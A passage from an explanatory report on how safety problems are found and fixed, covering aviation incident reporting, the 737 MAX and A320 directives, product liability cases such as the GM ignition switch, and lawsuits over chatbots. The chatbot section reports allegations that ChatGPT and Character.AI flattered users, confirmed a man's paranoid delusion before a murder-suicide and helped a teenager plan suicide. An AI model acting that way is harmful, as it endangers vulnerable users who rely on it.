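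In return for this data, the programme restricts who can see it. Even the NTSB may request information only about specific airline accidents, and it needs the programme board's approval both to get the information and to publish it.

European law relies less on voluntary reporting. Under EU Regulation 376/2014, pilots, mechanics, controllers and certain other staff must report listed kinds of occurrence within 72 hours. Their employer must tell the authorities within 72 hours of learning of the event. If the employer's analysis finds a safety risk, the employer must send the authorities any preliminary results and planned actions within 30 days of the original report, and final results normally within three months. The regulation also bars employers from punishing honest mistakes, though not wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

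The 15-day rule for drug companies limits only how long they may take to report. The European aviation rule also sets a time limit for the investigation, which can otherwise take years.

### Investigation without blame

ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, sets the standard for these no-blame investigations in Annex 13 to the international aviation treaty. The country where the accident happened normally leads. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built or registered, or where its operator is based, can also take part, so American investigators who know Boeing aircraft can help investigate a Boeing crash in Indonesia.

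Investigators should send a preliminary report within 30 days, so that other countries have the basic facts long before anyone has established the cause. They should publish the final report within 12 months if possible (Wood, 2026, *NTSB Final Report*). If they need longer, they should issue an update on each anniversary.

The NTSB asks the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to help with its investigations, because few outsiders know the aircraft as well as they do. This gives companies with a lot to lose a role in the investigation, but lawyers and insurers can't join, and the board writes its own conclusions.

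Federal law also keeps those conclusions out of damages trials. Suppose an engine breaks up and injures a passenger, and the NTSB decides that the manufacturer's inspectors missed a crack. The passenger can sue the manufacturer but can't show the jury the board's report. The passenger's lawyers can still use the investigators' separate factual reports, which include measurements and photographs, and can hire an expert who may reach the same conclusion.

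The rule is meant to keep the NTSB out of lawsuits over money, though it doesn't prevent those lawsuits. Engineers have less reason to be guarded with investigators when a jury will never read the report. The drawback is that jurors don't hear the opinion of the people who probably know most about the accident.

### The 737 MAX: a quick order and a slow repair

The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA can require them. When a fault makes an aircraft type unsafe, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to everyone who operates the type. Operators may have years to comply or may have to do so before the next flight. In an emergency, the FAA can skip the usual public comment. Other countries generally adopt the directives of the country that certified the design.

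An airline can't legally fly an aircraft that doesn't comply with an airworthiness directive. This makes a directive stronger than a warning on a drug label, provided it orders the right correction, which the first directive on the Boeing 737 MAX didn't do.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia with 189 people on board. The aircraft had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On this flight, MCAS received a false reading and pushed the nose down repeatedly. It read only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing had left the program out of the pilots' manual.

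The same aircraft had a near miss the day before, when the same fault occurred with a different crew. That crew switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. In the maintenance log, they did not mention switching off the motor or the stall warning that had shaken the controls for most of the flight. The crew that crashed, like the crew of TWA 514, never got the warning it needed.

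Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It added instructions to the flight manual for stopping an unwanted nose-down movement, but didn't mention MCAS or change the software. In December, FAA staff estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. A U.S. House committee later wrote that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety" after the first crash, Good Morning America reported.

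On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. Its pilots had followed the instructions to switch off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had done so.

| Correction after the Lion Air crash | Kind | Date | Lag |
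|---|---|---|---|
| Directive adds instructions to the flight manual | Use restriction | 7 November 2018 | 9 days |
| FAA grounds the fleet | Use restriction | 13 March 2019 | 4½ months |
| Directive requires new software and other changes | Repair in use | 18 November 2020 | 2 years |
| Congress requires makers to disclose more about automatic flight controls | Design change | December 2020 | 2 years 2 months |

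The new software compares readings from both sensors, acts only once for each high reading and leaves pilots enough control to overcome the software's commands. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020), pilots also needed simulator training for MCAS failures. The review had widened well beyond the original fault. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25* lists six design issues the FAA wanted corrected, only three of which were purely about MCAS.

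The FAA also had an advisory board review Boeing's changes. Its members came from NASA, the Air Force, the Transportation Department's Volpe research centre and the FAA itself. They had less at stake because none of them had worked on the original certification, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

Detection was almost immediate in this case because airliner crashes are obvious, and investigators suspected MCAS within weeks. Finding, testing and approving a working correction took nearly all of the two years. The December 2020 law then tried to prevent similar mistakes in later aircraft by requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command.

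### The A320: thousands of repairs in a few days

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down with its autopilot on. The crew diverted to Tampa, and Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) cites 15 reported injuries. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the flight controls. The computer at fault moves the wing and tail surfaces that make the aircraft roll, climb and descend. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, says a software update had introduced the weakness.

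On 28 November, Airbus alerted airlines and EASA issued an emergency directive. Around 6,000 aircraft were affected, more than half the A320-family aircraft in the world. Airlines had to install a safe version of the computer before the first flight on 30 November, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the repair. It had taken about a month to get from the first injury to a nearly complete repair, and the investigation took up most of that time.

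The A320 repair was much faster than Boeing's partly because it was much easier. On most of the aircraft, technicians only had to restore the previous software version, which took a few hours. Airlines had already flown that version safely for years, whereas Boeing had no earlier version of MCAS it could trust and had to develop and certify a new one. Some older A320s needed new hardware, which took longer to supply. The case shows how quickly airlines can install an existing correction, but it provides little evidence of how long it takes to design one.

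A directive can also ground aircraft before anyone has died. After a single incident, EASA and Airbus grounded much of the world's most widely used airliner family on a busy American holiday weekend. In 2026, EASA replaced the emergency directive with one that gave airlines other ways to comply.

### Washington: thousands of close calls

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. No mechanical fault in either aircraft contributed to the collision. The helicopter was on a route along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to runway 33. The route's maximum altitude on that stretch was 200 feet, and the NTSB warned in March 2025 that this could leave only about 75 feet between a helicopter and a landing airliner. Controllers mostly relied on the helicopter's pilots to see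 and avoid the other aircraft.

After the accident, investigators looked for earlier encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport. The NTSB's report gives the following counts:

| Source | Period | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to NASA | 1988–2024 | 33 |
| Airline pilots' reports to their companies' programmes | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 |
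| Army near-miss reports | October 2019–February 2025 | 0 |
| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile apart and less than 400 feet in height | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart and less than 200 feet in height | October 2021–December 2024 | 85 |

The gap between 33 and 15,214 seems to confirm that voluntary reports can't show how often something happens in aviation, as in drug safety. NASA warns users of its database that near misses may seem more common in one area simply because pilots there know the reporting system better. It considers the reports more useful for their accounts than for their number, because people explain what happened and why.

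Radar counts every encounter but doesn't show whether the pilots had seen each other, so many of the 15,214 encounters may have been normal. The 85 closest, about 26 a year, are more worrying. Airline pilots were sending their companies about 18 reports of close calls a year. The reports may not describe the same events, but pilots were clearly reporting the danger fairly often. Some of their reports mentioned runway 33. Others, including some from controllers, described helicopters flying too high and one controller doing two jobs, both of which happened on the night of the collision.

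The lack of an earlier collision was weak evidence that the airport was safe. The radar study covered 944,179 airline take-offs and landings over 39 months. By the rule of three, that many without a collision is still compatible with a risk as high as 1 in 315,000 per take-off or landing, or nearly one collision a year at this airport. Near misses were the best evidence available, and there were many of them.

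In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy (2026) explained to Congress why the FAA and others had not acted on this evidence. An automated FAA system flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed them focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near midair collision. The FAA had no standard definition of when two aircraft were too close, which made it hard to compare airports or track the danger over time.

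One measure available to the FAA made Reagan National look safer than average. Airliners carry a device that tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft gets too close. Near the airport, it gave 13.9 such commands per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide. But the device doesn't give these commands below 900 feet, because it would produce too many false alarms near the ground. The helicopter route crossed the approach to runway 33 well below that height.

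The evidence was also scattered. PSA, the airline that operated the jet, had no access to the radar data. Helicopter operators often didn't know that they had set off an alarm in an airliner. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters, and the brigade's pilots had not filed a single hazard report in the year before the accident. The protections that encourage people to share information also limited who could combine it. But they were only part of the problem, since the FAA could see most of the data and still missed the pattern.

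After a near miss in May 2013, controllers at the airport set up a working group on helicopters. They marked the place where the aircraft would later collide as a hotspot and recommended moving the route, but FAA managers didn't adopt the idea.

The FAA closed that stretch of the route on 14 March 2025, three days after an urgent recommendation from the NTSB. The closure came 44 days after the collision and nearly 12 years after the near miss that had prompted the working group. In its statement of the probable cause, the NTSB first listed the FAA's placement of the route and the FAA's failure to act on recommendations and data. An investigator inside the FAA might have found it harder to put the agency's own failures first.

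Closing the route was a use restriction, and the repairs to aircraft will take longer. The NTSB recommended that aircraft in busy airspace carry equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and warns the crew aloud. In a simulation, such a system gave the jet's pilots their first warning 59 seconds before the collision, instead of about 20. The NTSB had asked for similar equipment on some sightseeing aircraft after a 2019 collision in Alaska, but the FAA replied in November 2024 that its existing requirements were adequate. At the hearing on the Washington accident, an FAA official said the agency now supported a wider requirement.

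### How much safer has this made flying?

Flying has become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, and one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. No accident on a scheduled US passenger airline killed more than one person between February 2009 and the Washington collision in January 2025.

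The Commercial Aviation Safety Team makes the best-known claim that learning from incidents caused part of this improvement. The FAA and the industry formed the group in the late 1990s, after a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Its members study accidents and flight data, estimate how much risk each possible safety measure would remove, and voluntarily adopt the most promising ones. The team says the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008.

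That figure doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the team. The FAA itself also credits new aircraft and regulations, and no comparable group of American airlines went without the team's measures. Fatal crashes were also so rare that one or two more would have changed the percentage noticeably. The team's estimates for individual measures rest on experts' judgements about which past accidents each one would have prevented. NASA likewise says that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

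Learning is hard to separate from better technology, because some of the technology came from accidents. In December 1995, an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia. Its warning device measured the distance to the ground directly below, so the crew got a warning only seconds before impact. A newer device compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain and can warn of a mountain ahead. The FAA issued a rule in 2000 requiring the newer device and gave airlines until 2005 to fit it to existing aircraft. Crashes of this kind have since become very rare among airliners with the device. The safety team had made it one of its first priorities, so it counts as both learning and better technology.

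Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk of death from flying was more than 30 times higher in the least safe group of countries than in the safest. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, so aircraft design can't account for the whole difference. But the safer countries also have better-funded regulators, airports and pilot training, so the comparison can't show how much of their advantage comes from reporting and investigating what goes wrong.

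## What do lawsuits teach manufacturers, and how late?

Air crashes have their own official investigators, but tort law covers nearly any product, including those no specialist agency regulates. Manufacturers can learn from lawsuits in two ways. The damages a company expects to pay give it a reason to take care. Discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, can show what the company knew about a danger and when.

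### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a heater falls over and sets fire to a curtain. The owner can sue the maker for negligence, which means taking less care than a reasonable company would. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as an inequality. A company that omits a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a switch that cuts the power when the heater falls costs $2, and one heater in 10,000 without it causes a $100,000 fire. P × L is then $10, so the maker should have fitted the switch.

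The owner can also claim a design defect, meaning that the heater's design was too dangerous even if its maker had been careful. In many US states, the owner has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. In a claim for failure to warn, the owner argues that the maker did not disclose a danger it knew or should have known about. For any of these claims, the owner must also show that the fault caused the injury.

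Companies usually expect to pay less than P × L, because many injured people never sue. If a share *q* of injured people sue and win, the expected bill is *q* × P × L. In the heater example, a *q* of one in ten cuts the expected bill from $10 to $1, so the $2 switch no longer pays for itself. The share can be much lower. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) compared New York hospital records with malpractice claims and estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim.

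### The General Motors ignition switch

Staff at General Motors (GM) first recorded a problem with an ignition switch in 2001, while testing the Saturn Ion before its launch. The switch turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of position, which stopped the engine, cut the power steering and disabled the airbags. In 2002 the engineer in charge of the switch, Raymond DeGiorgio, approved it although it took less force to turn than GM's specification required.

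GM put the same switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, which went on sale in late 2004, and soon heard of engines cutting out. In 2005 its staff rejected a better switch because it would have added about 90 cents to the cost of a car and saved only 10 to 15 cents in warranty repairs. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that engineers had treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers because they didn't realise it also disabled the airbags. The prospect of damages could hardly have influenced the decision, since nobody making it expected any deaths.

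The first death now linked to the switch came in July 2005, when 16-year-old Amber Marie Rose crashed her Cobalt in Maryland. In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a new version of the switch with a longer plunger and a stronger spring, which made the key harder to turn. But he kept the old part number, so GM's records still showed a single switch. When GM's investigators later noticed that airbags were failing in older Cobalts but not in newer ones, they couldn't work out why.

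In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper, Keith Young, connected the switch with the airbags after a crash that killed two teenagers. GM had a copy of Young's report, but its engineers did not act on it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, considered opening an investigation that year but decided against it.

In March 2010 Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in a 2005 Cobalt, and her parents sued. Their expert, Mark Hood, took apart the car's switch and found that its internal parts differed from those in a replacement bought from a GM dealer. On 29 April 2013 the family's lawyer, Lance Cooper, questioned DeGiorgio about this evidence under oath in a deposition. DeGiorgio denied knowing of any change. That autumn the supplier, Delphi, handed over the 2006 approval form with DeGiorgio's signature, and GM notified NHTSA of a recall in February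 2014.

| Correction to the GM switch | Kind | Date | Lag from first linked death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM tells dealers to advise drivers to remove heavy items from key rings | Use restriction | December 2005 | 5 months |
| GM approves a stronger switch for new cars | Design change | April 2006 | 9 months |
| GM recalls cars already sold | Repair in use | February 2014 | 8½ years |

GM had improved its new cars years before the Meltons sued. Their lawsuit helped the people still driving the old ones, but the deposition came more than three years after Brooke Melton's death, and the recall came nine months after that. The recall eventually covered 2.6 million cars, and GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

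Discovery can also discourage employees from writing down what they know. In 2014 NHTSA published a GM training presentation from 2008 that listed 69 words for staff to avoid in written reports. It gave "does not perform to design" as a substitute for "defect". Such wording may protect a company in court, but it makes a dangerous fault harder for its engineers to recognise.

### What anaesthetists learned from closed claims

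A single lawsuit took years to expose GM's switch, but American anaesthetists found a way to learn from hundreds of lawsuits at once. In the mid-1980s, when their malpractice premiums were among the highest in medicine, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project. Volunteers visited insurers, read the files of finished claims and recorded details of each injury on a standard form. The files often contained medical records, sworn testimony and expert opinions, which is far more than a typical report of a drug side effect contains.

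*Adverse Respiratory Events in Anesthesia* (Caplan, Posner and colleagues, 1990) analysed 1,541 claims. Breathing problems accounted for 34%, and 85% of those patients died or suffered brain damage. In 94 cases a doctor had put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe. Doctors usually checked a tube's position by listening to the patient's chest. Where the files recorded this check, it had given false reassurance in 48% of cases. The pooled claims showed that the test itself was unreliable, whereas a doctor who saw this mistake once in a career might blame it on carelessness.

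A device that measures carbon dioxide in exhaled breath can reveal a misplaced tube within a few breaths. By 1991 the society's standards required doctors to check for carbon dioxide after inserting a tube, and to monitor oxygen in the blood with a pulse oximeter, a sensor that clips to a finger. Harvard's teaching hospitals had already adopted monitoring standards in 1985 after reviewing their own losses, and the society had issued its first standards in 1986, so the project wasn't the only reason for these requirements.

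It is harder to show that the new monitors saved lives. In *Trends in Anesthesia-related Death and Brain Damage* (2006), Cheney, Posner and colleagues found that the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell between 1975 and 2000. But the fall did not seem to follow the spread of the two monitors. A Danish-led randomised trial of pulse oximetry in about 20,000 patients, published in 1993, found that oximetry helped doctors spot low oxygen but did not reduce complications after surgery. Even that trial may have been too small to detect an effect on deaths, which are rare.

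Like drug reports, the claims don't include the total number of exposures, in this case the number of anaesthetics given. Insurers release a file only once the claim is closed, so researchers usually see an injury several years after it happened.

### The dispute over product liability

George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed staff at large manufacturers for *Designing Safer Products* (1983), a study for the research organisation RAND. They found that liability influenced safety work at these companies more than regulation or market pressure did. But designers learned from it only that they had to be careful, not how to do so or how much care was enough. A verdict concerns one product in one accident, and another jury may reach the opposite conclusion about the same design.

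In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that for widely sold products, regulation and the fear of losing customers already give companies good reasons to take care. Studies of cars, small aircraft and vaccines had not shown that liability reduced accidents. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people, many of whom have insurance. Polinsky and Shavell estimated that legal expenses come to more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

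John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky (2010) replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that buyers often can't see a danger and regulators often miss it. They considered the statistical studies too few and too narrow to justify such a broad conclusion. They also argued that an injured person has a right to hold the manufacturer to account, whether or not the lawsuit prevents another accident.

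The GM case supports their point about hidden dangers, because drivers could not inspect the inside of the ignition switch and NHTSA had declined to investigate. It is weaker evidence that damages make companies careful, because GM had been settling claims over Cobalt crashes for years without a recall. Rofecoxib is weaker evidence still, because most of the lawsuits came after Merck had withdrawn the drug.

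In 1994 Congress created a rare natural experiment when it ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that an aircraft became about 14% less likely to have an accident once its maker was no longer liable. Owners and pilots probably took more care when they could no longer sue the maker. This is good evidence that liability affects how people use a product, but we can learn little from it about design, since the makers had built these aircraft long before the law changed.

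For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), Joanna Schwartz surveyed health care professionals across the United States and interviewed 35 people responsible for risk and patient safety in hospitals to learn how hospitals use the information in lawsuits. Many hospitals used claims to find errors that their own reporting systems had missed, and sometimes learned more from the files about how an error had happened. Fear of lawsuits seemed to reduce openness less than critics supposed. However, these accounts came from people whose job is to learn from mistakes, and the study didn't measure whether fewer patients were harmed.

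Liability can also remove useful products. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) studied what happened after a maker of defective jaw implants went bankrupt around 1990. Patients sued the large chemical companies that had supplied its materials, including DuPont, which had sold only a few cents' worth of plastic for each implant. DuPont largely won in court, but it and other suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Patenting of new implants then fell by about a third compared with other medical devices, so the lawsuits had discouraged work on products very different from the one that caused the harm.

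The evidence that lawsuits uncover information is stronger than the evidence that expected damages lead to safer designs, so it matters who gets to see that information.

### Sealed settlements

Most lawsuits end in a settlement, and companies often require the other side to keep the terms or the evidence secret. GM settled confidentially with the Meltons in September 2013, five months before the recall. If Cooper had never taken DeGiorgio's deposition, a similar settlement could have kept the changed part hidden longer. In the 1990s, secret settlements helped conceal a pattern of Firestone tyres coming apart on Ford Explorers, and NHTSA did not open its investigation until 2000.

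Secrecy keeps others from learning what a lawsuit uncovered, even though the expensive investigation is already done. For *Hidden Injustice*, a 2019 investigation, Reuters examined the 115 largest groups of federal product-defect cases from the previous 20 years and found that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health or safety in about half of them. The injured person may have good reasons to agree to secrecy, such as privacy or a larger payment, but other users of the product have no say in the agreement.

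After the Firestone deaths, Congress required carmakers to send NHTSA regular reports of death and injury claims. Carmakers can no longer hide a claim from the regulator by settling it, though a settlement can still keep secret what the lawyers found. GM reported claims over the Cobalt under this law, but NHTSA still missed the pattern.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

The first major test for AI was a lawsuit that Megan Garcia filed in October 2024 against Google and Character Technologies, the developer of the chatbot app Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of talking to characters on the app. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) reports that a federal judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. The companies had argued that the US constitution's protection of free speech covered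 the chatbot's output, but the judge declined to decide that question.

The judge treated the app as a product and let Garcia bring design-defect claims over faults in the app, but not over the "ideas or expressions" within it, as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. A missing age check would be a fault in the app, while a character's opinion about death might be an expression. This distinction will often be hard to draw for a language model, because its design largely consists of what it is likely to write.

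K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) notes that claims against a company further up the supply chain also survived this early stage. Such claims could give developers of general-purpose models a reason to care about harm from their customers' products. But they could also put developers in a position like DuPont's, where the safest response may be to stop supplying the riskiest uses, including some valuable ones.

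In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case before a jury decided it, along with several similar cases, and did not disclose the terms. Other developers can read the judge's ruling, but they can't learn from a trial what the two companies knew or which features a jury would have blamed.

The largest group of AI injury cases concerns OpenAI's ChatGPT. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. On 3 February 2026, a judge of the Superior Court of California joined 12 lawsuits into one coordinated proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). The lawyers who requested this blamed design choices such as ChatGPT's persistent memory, humanlike manner and tendency to agree with users. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all the cases until another judge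 took over and barred new discovery motions in the meantime.

By December 2026, 33 coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, in which case the stricter rules on defective products would not apply and the families would have to rely mainly on negligence.

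OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. The Raines say that ChatGPT deepened his isolation and helped him plan his death. A jury would have to decide from one person's history what would have happened without the chatbot.

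Even a series of verdicts wouldn't show how often ChatGPT contributes to suicide. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If they died by suicide at the world average of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, roughly 63,000 would die that way each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. ChatGPT could also prevent some deaths and contribute to others. An investigator would need to compare rates among similar people with different exposure, as CDC did for RotaShield. But a court can read a complete chat history, which may give far more detail about how a safeguard failed than a comparison of rates could.

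Courts can also act quickly when a request is narrow. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco judge to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT, saying he used it to plan threats against her. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI had suspended the account on 8 April and the woman sued the next day. The judge kept the account blocked and gave OpenAI until 17 April to hand over the chat logs, but did not order any change to the model.

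Injuries to people who never used the chatbot also raise the question of whom a developer must protect. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In another case, a man killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop a lawsuit by the man's estate, though the ruling left open whether ChatGPT was to blame.

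### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The main charge is deception, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states accuse OpenAI of telling people, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

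Under consumer protection law, a state has to show that OpenAI misled people, but it generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. These cases are therefore easier to bring than the families' cases, but designers may learn less from them, because a company can correct a misleading promise by changing its advertising.

Eight states suing OpenAI are asking for penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Florida had sued in June, and Oregon sued on 17 November for at least $2 billion and stronger safeguards, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Judges in ten states could therefore reach different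 conclusions about the same model.

### Did the lawsuits change the chatbots?

Both companies changed their products soon after families sued. They were also under other pressure at the time:

| Product change | Date | Recent lawsuits | Other recent pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI adds suicide-prevention messages and announces limits for minors | October 2024 | Garcia, the same week | Press coverage of Setzer's death |
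| ChatGPT gets parental controls | 29 September 2025 | Raine, 26 August | Letter from attorneys general; federal inquiry |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors | November 2025 | Three families, September | Federal inquiry; new California law |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Florida, June; dozens of private cases | Multistate investigation |

The parental controls are the strongest example of a change that a lawsuit may have caused. OpenAI promised them on the day the Raines sued and released them 34 days later. They addressed a central complaint in the lawsuit, that parents couldn't find out when their child was in distress. But pressure from regulators may also have contributed. A coalition of attorneys general had written to AI companies days before the lawsuit, and the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots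 and children in September.

Character Technologies cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons for ending open-ended chats for minors, and did not mention the lawsuits. That omission is weak evidence that the lawsuits had no effect, because a defendant has obvious reasons not to credit the people suing it. The California law is a plausible alternative cause, since the governor signed it in October and it required chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to limit sexual content shown to minors.

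Meta, which these families had not sued, announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to block their teenagers' private chats with its AI characters. Pressure on the whole industry therefore seems to explain at least part of the change. The lawsuits added to that pressure because journalists and legislators quoted the chat logs in the families' complaints. The lawsuits have probably had their main effect so far through this publicity. No court had awarded the families damages or ordered any of the changes in the table.

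Internal documents could show when and why OpenAI began work on the controls. *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports that the states investigating the company since June 2026 have demanded such records. If engineers had planned the controls before the Raines sued, the lawsuit may only have made OpenAI launch them sooner.

The lags are short compared with GM's recall. OpenAI released parental controls five and a half months after Adam Raine died, and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors took effect 21 months after Setzer's death. But a correction may not work even after it is released. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, found that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended.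 The group urged OpenAI to limit the chatbot to adults until it had a safe version for teenagers.

### Meta and the longer clock

Earlier lawsuits against Meta suggest how long the states' cases could take. A group of attorneys general began investigating Instagram's effects on young people in November 2021, after a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research. The litigation by 42 attorneys general began in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Fortune reports that Meta settled with nearly every state in August 2026 for $18 billion and agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram.

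Meta's settlement came almost five years after the investigation began and nearly three years after the states sued. Meta had made some changes before then, including introducing special Instagram accounts for teenagers in September 2024. The settlement did not bind its competitors, although Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar measures. Private cases were moving even more slowly. In August 2026 lawyers were arguing over the second and third test trials among thousands of lawsuits, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*.

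If the October 2026 cases take as long as those against Meta, they will end in the middle of 2029, after the product has changed many times. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, written by lawyers for some of the families, says that the coordinated cases arise from one model, GPT-4o. OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT in February 2026, ten days after the judge coordinated the cases. Developers could still learn from a verdict about features that newer models share, such as memory and flattery, but it would come too late to fix GPT-4o for the people who used it.

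### New liability rules in Europe

The European Union has tried to settle in advance some of the questions that are delaying the American cases. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software, including AI that people use over the internet, as a product. Manufacturers can be liable even if they were not careless, and the harm can include medically recognised damage to mental health.

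The directive also makes evidence easier to get in Europe, where many countries have nothing as broad as American discovery. A person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The company can then try to prove otherwise. Courts must protect trade secrets, so the evidence may help the injured person without reaching other developers.

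Each member state has to put the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's government, for example, approved a bill in December 2025 and sent it to parliament. A directive doesn't by itself give an injured person rights against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts therefore have to apply the older rules until the new law passes, interpreting those rules in line with the directive where they can.

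Even in countries that are ready, the new rules cover only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A model released earlier stays under the old rules unless its developer substantially modifies it. For newer models, the developer can be liable after release for a defect that an update introduces, and for failing to supply a security update that would have kept the product safe.

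## How does vulnerability disclosure get software repaired, and does it change how software is built?

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another customer's messages. Security researchers often report these flaws before any attacker has used them, so much of vulnerability disclosure deals with near misses. By contrast, a family can sue a chatbot company only after someone is hurt. Software repairs are also unusually easy to distribute because a vendor can send one patch to millions of devices, whereas GM had to get each car back to a garage.

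### From a private report to a public patch

On 1 September 2025, Google Project Zero told Samsung about a flaw in the code its phones use to open images. Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Its standard notice, reproduced in Google Project Zero (2019), gives the vendor 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor does so, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise it publishes them at the deadline.

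Samsung released its fix after 36 days. Google Project Zero's log for 2025 shows that the first phone known to have the fix, a Galaxy S24 Ultra, got it three weeks later.

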